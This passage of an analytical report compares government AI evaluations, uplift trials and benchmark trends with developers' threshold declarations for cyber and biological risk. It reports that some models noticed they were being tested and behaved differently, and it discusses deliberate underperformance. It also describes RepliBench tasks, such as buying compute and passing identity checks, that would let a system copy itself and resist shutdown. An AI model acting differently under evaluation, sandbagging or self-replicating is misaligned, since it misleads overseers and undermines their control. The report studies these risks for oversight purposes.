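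| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |

The university-level limit lasted at most 212 days, from 20 May to 18 December 2024. This comparison is loose because the challenges were different and models had ten tries at each one in December, up from three in April. Success on expert tasks rose fastest, from zero to 73% in about a year. But UK AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on expert tasks, 20 times its allowance for the easier ones, so the rows do not show that models improved faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

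### Two joint tests with the US institute

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested two models before release. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. Each model's score appears here beside the best older model's score from the same report.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model, November | o1 | Best older model, December |
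|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

In the third row, 100% represents the largest improvement that people had made to the model. For o1's apprentice-level score, the table uses the full report's figure of 46%. The December summary gives 36%, which may be a copying error because it matches Claude's score in the November summary. Using 36% would put o1 ten points behind an older model instead of level with it.

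Scores can also change between reports when the models stay the same. In December the institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the three models they had used in November. The best apprentice-level score among those four was 36% in November and 46% in December. On the machine-learning test, their best score fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes may not have run every comparison model each time, and they may have changed the number of attempts or the software around the models. A ten-point difference between two of their reports is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

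The clearest limit that US AISI stated was in biology. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly below human experts in every area tested except reading data tables. But when US AISI gave the model bioinformatics software in the same round of testing, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so the limit no longer held for that subject.

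### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must complete a long series of actions, because real attackers have to combine many skills that hacking puzzles test one at a time. The Trends Report gives results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two.

One cyber range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking full control. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, finished in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

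Mythos Preview's attempts were more uneven than those averages suggest. Its three completed attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. The fact that Opus 4.6 completed only half of the steps was therefore weak evidence that complete attacks were far away.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range six times in ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times in ten. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates those results to 13 May.

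The time between a statement that models cannot do a task and a model doing it depends on which statement starts the count and how often the model must succeed. The first threshold in the table is one completed attempt, dated to the announcement of Mythos Preview. The second is success in at least half of the attempts, dated to the May results.

| Counted from | To one completion, 7 April 2026 | To half of attempts, 13 May 2026 |
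|---|---|---|
| No model completes a long software task, 20 May 2024 | 687 days | 723 days |
| Models mostly fail the later stages of a range, 18 December 2025 | 110 days | 146 days |
| Opus 4.6 averages 16 steps, released 1–10 February 2026 | 56–65 days | 92–101 days |

Raising the threshold from one completion to half adds 36 days in every row. This lengthens the interval by about 5% for the oldest starting point and by more than half for Opus 4.6. The choice of starting point matters far more, and the oldest one is the least comparable because it concerns software tasks rather than hacking. The last row is the best measure of how quickly performance changed on this particular range, but it starts from a model's release, before outsiders could read UK AISI's result for Opus 4.6.

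Ten attempts are too few to show exactly when either bar was met. A model that finishes the range one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 might have had a small chance of success. A model that succeeds half the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time, so the April version of Mythos Preview may already have met the second bar. If it had, the extra 36 days are due to chance.

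UK AISI also warned that the range is easier than most real targets because it has no defenders and does not penalize models for setting off security alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone first gave it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. In May the institute was still developing tests with active defences. If the threshold is an attack on a defended network, these results give no end date, so the interval is right-censored.

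A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed it. A newer version, which the developer did not announce as a new model, completed it three times in ten. The inability to complete the range therefore lasted at most 36 days after the model's announcement.

In a later post, UK AISI found that on the same tests an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges. That put it four to seven months behind the best models. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anthropic's restrictions on who can use Mythos Preview would then no longer keep the capability from attackers.

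### Self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running would be harder to shut down. UK AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills involved, on 22 April 2025. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. RepliBench was not published until 2025, so the 2023 figure presumably comes from testing an older model later. Nobody could have relied on it in 2023 as a statement that models were unable to replicate themselves. UK AISI dates the results by each model's release, so the gap of a little over two years measures how fast the models improved, not how long a published reassurance lasted.

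UK AISI's main caveat is that RepliBench contains simplified versions of real actions. The best models were good at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves on to new machines and stay there. In real conditions, a system would have to complete several stages in a row without being detected. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. UK AISI considered real-world success unlikely and had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

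### Chemistry and biology

UK AISI never recorded an early limit on models' abilities in science like the one it recorded in hacking. In the April 2024 tests, most of the five models did about as well as human experts on more than 600 questions. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question.

Experts scored 38% on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions. By the end of 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. A model first beat experts at diagnosing failed experiments in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that UK AISI tested could do so.

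The institute also asked models to write complete laboratory protocols and scored the protocols out of ten. A score below five meant that an essential component was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory work confirmed some of them. In December 2025, models still often failed to design whole plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but made mistakes such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

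These results look inconsistent with US AISI's November 2024 finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed well below experts. The two institutes used different questions, and US AISI had avoided textbook knowledge, on which it considered models already close to experts. UK AISI's biology findings could have helped explain the difference, but it withheld them from both joint reports.

### Official results beside the developers' declarations

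UK AISI published its finding of expert-level answers in biology 367 days before Anthropic adopted precautions for Claude Opus 4 and 423 days before OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent. This gap does not show that the companies were late, because a person may get an expert answer from a model and still be unable to make a weapon. The first feasible protocols, which are closer to what the thresholds describe, appeared roughly half a year before the companies' decisions.

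In cybersecurity, whether models succeeded before or after OpenAI first treated one as High depends on the task. Models began completing expert-level puzzles in spring 2025, at most 310 days before that decision, but none finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" until 61 days after it. GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI treated as High, did not finish the range in any of its five attempts at the full token budget when UK AISI tested it.

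That supports the view that OpenAI's decision was a precaution taken before a model could reliably run a whole attack. Five attempts are not many, though, and a model can also reach High by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities, which the range does not test separately. OpenAI declared Critical later still, for Astra, 147 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Critical requires success against hardened systems, which "The Last Ones" does not contain.

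The institutes' AI research tests match the thresholds least closely. They use short, well-defined engineering tasks, and a model can be good at these long before it speeds up a company's research. In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved 57% of the best human improvement on US AISI's machine-learning tasks. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met 721 days later.

### Short access and missing thresholds

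The institutes tested each model for what they called "a limited period" before its release. In the full report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that real users would probably find further ways to improve its performance. The version of o1 they received had faults in its tool use, which they partly worked around, and they said a better version might score higher. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost.

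The Trends Report suggests what extra time might achieve. UK AISI did two weeks of concentrated work on the software around one leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. SecureBio had only 18 days to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator with that much time would have to spend most of it on such improvements or publish a score that understates what the model can do.

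A cap on tokens has a similar effect. UK AISI usually caps its tests at 2.5 million tokens, and it kept that cap when it estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When the institute removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth every time. A reader who saw only the capped result might have recorded a limit that a user could remove by letting the model use more tokens.

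UK AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests. Without that access, an institute cannot fully show that a model lacks a capability, even if the model fails every task. It also cannot be sure that the model is trying. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search covered models only up to late 2025, so it cannot settle the suspicion about GPT-6.2.

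Even with more time, these scores would not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, because UK AISI has not published a number of completions on "The Last Ones" that would make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards. In May 2026 it also wrote that its evidence could not be used to predict when AI would reach any particular threshold. According to the Trends Report, the institute compares models with the developers' own thresholds, but the report gives only combined results and doesn't name models or companies. The official verdicts most useful for this count may therefore exist but be unpublished.

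Even when the institutes published a joint report, it came out after the model's release, 28 days later for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days later for o1. OpenAI's system card for o1 mentioned the institutes' tests but did not include the results, so on release day the public had only the company's own assessment.

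## Controlled studies of whether models help people

Government institutes and developers mostly test what a model can do by itself. Uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do, so measuring it requires comparing people who work with the model to a control group who work without it. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in their access to the model. Any difference in results larger than chance would explain is then probably due to the model.

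In biology, exclusion statements and declared crossings are claims about uplift, and controlled trials are the most direct way to check them. Researchers have run only a few, and the results don't fully match the declarations. In the summer of 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI were adopting precautions for their newest models, novices with access to leading models were no more likely to finish a demanding set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. But models from that period more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems.

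### Two trials in January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a trial at RAND, a US research organisation, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Expert judges scored how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

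The same month, OpenAI published the 100-person trial behind its conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

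On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 points higher for completeness. None of these differences was statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a difference that large more than 5% of the time. The experts may have gained more partly because only they had a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions.

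A lack of significance means little unless the study had enough power. Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the model really does have an effect of a given size. For two groups of n people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. OpenAI compared 25 experts who had GPT-4 with 25 who did not, so the smallest difference was about 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose that the standard deviation was two points. The trial could then reliably detect only a gain of about 1.6 points, nearly twice what OpenAI observed. If GPT-4's true benefit to experts was 0.88 points, a trial of this size would miss it about two times in three.

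OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed it to detect only very large effects. RAND's trial had even less power. Even if it had divided its 15 teams as evenly as possible, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 1.4 standard deviations. In March 2024, Walsh wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two studies' findings "should not be considered conclusive".

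This affects the start of the 533-day interval in biology. "At most a mild uplift" puts an upper limit on GPT-4's help that the trial could not establish. With a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval for experts would run from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 2.0. A gain of two points out of ten might be worrying. OpenAI could safely have made the weaker claim that it had found no clear evidence of a large uplift.

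### The trial behind Anthropic's precaution

Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without its models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials found notable uplift for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards for Opus 4. Anthropic still classed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as below its threshold, so it did not treat every measurable uplift as enough to cross it.

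Zhang and colleagues also criticised earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. With ten people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. If such a small trial finds a clear effect, the estimate is probably too high, because a modest difference would not have been clear.

A large difference in a small trial is weak evidence that a model provides meaningful uplift, but it can justify a precaution because it is a good reason to doubt that meaningful uplift can be ruled out. The trial also could not show whether participants would succeed in a laboratory, because they wrote plans but did not carry them out.

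### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, the few published laboratory trials were mostly short or had no more than about ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience attempted a basic exercise with bacteria, using either an AI reasoning model or only the internet.

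*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then reported a much larger trial by the research group Active Site. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the separate filters that normally stop dangerous answers.

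The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did so. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal.

People with models still did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result could easily be luck.

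Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. When they split the tasks into smaller steps, the group with AI access was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps.

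### How large an effect the laboratory trial could miss

Suppose that access to AI really doubles a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The difference to be detected is then 0.066. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.132 × 0.868/77) ≈ 0.048

The expected difference is therefore about 1.38 standard errors. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, so a significant result needed a difference of about 1.645 standard errors. A trial of this size would detect a true doubling about 39% of the time.

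The exact test they used is slightly stricter than this approximation. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result, but a true doubling would produce only about ten on average.

The researchers' own calculation gives a similar result. Their study had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so when success is rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the success rate. A study would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

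Hong and colleagues had not planned for such low power. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Experts and skilled forecasters expected rates of 12% and 27%, which were also much higher than the trial produced. The tasks proved so hard that nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, which left little room for a difference to show.

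"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, while "no meaningful uplift" is the stronger claim that any effect is too small to matter. To support it, researchers have to decide what size of uplift would matter and show that their whole interval lies below that size. The table shows this test applied to the laboratory trial, where the intervals for the core tasks and for a typical task both have an upper limit of 2.62.

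| Smallest uplift that would matter | Does the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the success rate | No |
| 2 times | No |
| 3 times | Yes, at the 95% level |
| 5 times | Yes |

The trial therefore supports "no meaningful uplift" only if a doubling would not be meaningful. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's biology threshold includes a number that would settle this. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 models provided less than a fivefold uplift, but forecasters might also worry about a smaller one.

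Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the trial gave "some confidence there was not a large effect", along with signs of modest help. An exclusion statement could fairly cite the trial as some evidence against a large effect, but not as evidence that the models gave no help.

### Problems solved at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked only on screen. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with models and working without them, while the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did only one or the other. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

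Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The lower end of the interval is far above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. On three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

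UK AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The laboratory trial and the computer-based one used models from about the same months, so the models' general ability cannot explain much of the difference in results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Its explanation is that novices in the laboratory lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and struggle to put into words. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique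 instead of only describing it.

One of the laboratory trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial tested whether novices could turn such knowledge into results, and most could not.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND published on 6 November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue that tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. They studied participants' notebooks and conversations with the models from one of the three core tasks. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The models often gave them wrong advice.

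In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Many had also asked for wrong ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. If better advice had led all 60 to use the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished this task instead of 12.

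That estimate is optimistic because the people who made the right choices were probably more capable in other ways too. Even so, it suggests that wrong advice held back many novices who might have managed the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with newer models could therefore find a larger effect, though novices might still get stuck at a later step.

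The way people used the models also limited how much the models helped. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often beat novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

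If users' inexperience was part of what limited uplift, uplift can grow without a new release as people learn to use existing models. A "no meaningful uplift" statement based on a trial with inexperienced users could then stop being true even though the model hasn't changed.

### A trial with a 2026 model

Amazon ran the largest planning trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026). The paper reports 527 participants with a little scientific training, though the group sizes in its results add up to 531. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unnamed pre-release model and some with only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model.

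Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as "material" uplift. The difference had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and at least 10% of the scale's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale. This rule avoids the main weakness of the 2024 trials because it separates whether an effect exists from whether it is large enough to matter.

By this measure, Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested. Gupta and colleagues found the least uplift in biology, although experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist's in 19% of biology cases. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without improving a plan much, presumably because novices can find many of the same facts online.

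The biology result is stronger evidence against a large effect than anything from January 2024. Gupta and colleagues compared 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who did not, enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation on a single measure. Correcting for many tests raises that figure somewhat.

Their rule can still miss uplift that matters by their own definition. If the true gain is exactly one point, the measured gain will fall below one point about half the time, however many people take part. The model also had to reach one point in two comparisons, one for people writing a plan from scratch and one for people improving an existing one. The rule would therefore usually miss a model near the limit, which makes "no material uplift" easier to report than it should be.

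Gupta and colleagues did not name the model, so nobody can match their finding to a developer's exclusion statement. The finding shows that a model tested in 2026, more than a year after Anthropic and OpenAI first took precautions, could still fail to improve novices' biological attack plans by a preset margin. But Amazon's model may have been weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and nobody carried out the plans. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published, so the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND is the closest evidence on how one might turn out.

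### Were the declarations early?

The laboratory trial is a much better test of Anthropic's decision to take precautions with Claude Opus 4 than of OpenAI's decision to do so with ChatGPT agent, so any evidence it gives that the precautions came too early applies more strongly to Anthropic.

Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day and o3 throughout, but OpenAI had placed o3 below High. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, became available on 7 August, only 15 days before the trial ended, and ChatGPT agent is not among the models that Hong and colleagues list. For most of the trial, then, a finding of little uplift from OpenAI's models is what one would expect from the company's own classifications.

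If Anthropic's declaration was early, the models of that summer did not give novices meaningful help, and models actually crossed the threshold after the trial. Anthropic's exclusion of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then have lasted at least 92 days longer than the record shows. The crossing could have come as late as 1 September 2026, the date of Anthropic's positive finding on Mythos 5.1.

The trial may instead have missed a real effect because it was too small or because its users could not get enough out of the models. In that case, the declaration could have been right or even late. Zhang and colleagues measured their large uplift mostly without Opus 4, which only 11% of participants used. If gains like these count as meaningful help with a weapon, some models that developers had ruled out may already have crossed the threshold. However, participants could combine several models, so the study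 cannot show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone would have been enough.

The table gives the effect of each assumption on Anthropic's intervals for known weapons.

| When the threshold was really crossed | First-exclusion interval | Remaining life of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| By Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | At most 357 days | None |
| With Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 444 days | 87 days |
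| After the laboratory trial, 22 August 2025 | More than 536 days | More than 179 days |
| With Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 911 days | 554 days |

The trial is consistent with Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it could not rule out meaningful uplift. Three months later, the trial's results from 153 people could not rule out a doubling either. The precaution was therefore reasonable on the evidence, and 22 May 2025 is still the right end date for an interval that ends with a precaution.

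If the interval ends when a model actually gives meaningful help, the trial is moderate evidence for a later date, because it makes a large effect on complete novices in the summer of 2025 unlikely. But Anthropic's threshold concerns people with, for example, a science degree, and most participants were undergraduates with little biology experience. Someone with more training might have noticed the models' mistakes and gained more from their good advice. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the models' effect on the cell-growing task, the only task for which they could check this properly.

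Trials like this one also take too long to guide a release. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Either company's final exclusion statement in biology lasted about half that long. When Rodriguez and colleagues explained part of the result in November, Anthropic had already judged that its newer model had the capability.

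## Comparison with benchmark lifetimes and capability doubling times

Trials with people take too long to run for every release, so developers base many of their "no meaningful uplift" statements on benchmarks. Their dates can be checked against how long benchmarks stay hard for the best models and how fast those models improve. Both suggest that models pass a limit set just beyond the current best within a few months, which is about as long as most of the gaps between a developer's last such statement and the crossing of the threshold. Neither can show when models crossed a threshold that nobody has tied to a score, and in biology, practical help to users seems to have grown far more slowly than test scores.

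### How long a test stays hard

A benchmark's lifetime runs from its launch to its saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months.

The tests behind exclusion statements are harder to date because companies often build them privately. Most rows in the table therefore start with an early model's result or release, not the test's launch, and cover only part of the test's life. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected several companies' scores on the two biology tests and judged which tests had saturated.

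| Test | Count starts | Count ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long written questions on biological threats | 8 August 2024: partly saturated by GPT-4o | 7 August 2025: saturated at all five stages by GPT-5 | 364 days |
| OpenAI's 63 replacement hacking challenges | 5 February 2026: release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which usually fails them | 9 July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.7% | 154 days |
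| METR's set of 228 tasks, mostly in software | 29 January 2026: launch | 8 May 2026: METR warns of a ceiling | 99 days |
| ExploitBench | 9 July 2026: card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 78.5% | 1 September 2026: Astra scores 100% | 54 days |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 8 August 2024: GPT-4o scores about 30% | Still running: about 52% in April 2026 | More than 600 days |

METR's row is the only one that starts with a launch. METR (2026) enlarged its task set to measure stronger models, raising the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that the new set was "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

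The Virology Capabilities Test has kept distinguishing between models for longer than the other benchmarks, but it stopped being useful for ruling out expert-level knowledge much earlier. Expert virologists score about 22% on it, and GPT-4o already scored higher when OpenAI graded its biological risk as Low. A developer could not have used this test to argue that GPT-4o knew less than an expert, and would have needed a different argument, such as that a novice cannot turn good answers into laboratory results.

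The scores are approximate, and Anterola and colleagues made at least one mistake in the table that reports them. They cite RAND's trial as evidence that GPT-4o gave no significant uplift, but RAND used models from the summer of 2023.

### How saturation ends an exclusion

An inability argument depends on models failing tests that any dangerous model would pass. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a harmless model may pass too.

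Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could help someone make a weapon. A model with that ability would always pass the test, and 20% of harmless models would also pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds by five (1/0.2), so the probability rises from 10% to about 36%. A few releases later, 80% of harmless models pass. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the probability rises from 10% to about 12%.

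In the second case, the developer has found almost no evidence of danger. But the model no longer fails the test, and only a failure would have brought the probability of danger close to zero. If the developer's policy requires it to rule the danger out, it has to treat the model as over the threshold or find a harder test.

OpenAI's long written questions lost their value in this way. They mainly test the planning stage of a biological attack, and Anterola and colleagues do not use them as a main indicator because models now score near the maximum. A near-perfect score does not show whether anyone could obtain the materials, grow an organism or keep it stable.

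Developers have also reached opposite verdicts on models that saturated the same test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI declared the model Critical. thezvi describes the benchmark as "essentially saturated" by Mythos 5.2, yet Anthropic kept that model below its upper cyber tier. Astra is far from saturating OpenAI's newer version of the test, so a developer could in principle use that version to argue that weaker models have not crossed a threshold.

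How long an exclusion lasts therefore depends partly on how quickly people write harder tests. Without harder tests, exclusions end early because developers can't be sure they still hold. But since no model passes every test, developers who keep finding new tasks that models fail can go on publishing exclusions after the original concern has come true.

### Doubling times

METR's time horizon gives a continuous measure of progress where a benchmark score would hit its maximum. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs, and fits a curve to the results:

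probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean it works alone for two hours.

In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161), and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed came from a change in the tasks. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth between them look faster.

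In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model keeps that figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. When the institute applied the same 80% standard to METR's software results, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Other researchers have found a slower pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which used METR's method and ten professional security experts. The study found that the length of the hacking tasks that models completed doubled every 9.8 months from 2019, and every 5.7 months from 2024.

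These groups all find that progress has sped up in recent years. Epoch AI found this speedup in three of four measures, including METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. It attributes the speedup to reasoning models, which improved about two to three times as fast as other models, but it could not determine a precise growth rate.

### From a doubling time to a duration

If a capability doubles every D days, its level after T days is the present level multiplied by 2^(T/D). Setting that equal to the threshold level and solving for T gives the expected time to the crossing:

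T = D × log₂(threshold level / present level)

METR's 16-hour ceiling is one of the few thresholds whose level is known. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The ceiling, 960 minutes, is three times as long, or 1.58 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, a model should have reached it about 140 days later, around 13 April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and METR published its warning when it added that model to the tracker.

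The forecast came within six days largely by luck. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which would put the crossing anywhere from 35 to 221 days after the release. A doubling time of 131 days instead of 89 would have moved the central forecast to 207 days.

Nobody has published a capability level for the developers' thresholds, so the formula can only be used backwards, to calculate growth from elapsed time. The table shows how much capability would have grown at different doubling times in the 546 days from OpenAI's first exclusion in hacking to its first model at High, and in the 208 days from that model to the Critical finding.

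| Doubling time | Growth in 546 days | Growth in 208 days |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hacking, 8 months | 4.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, 5.7 months | 8.9 times | 2.3 times |
| UK AISI, hacking, 4.7 months | 14 times | 2.7 times |
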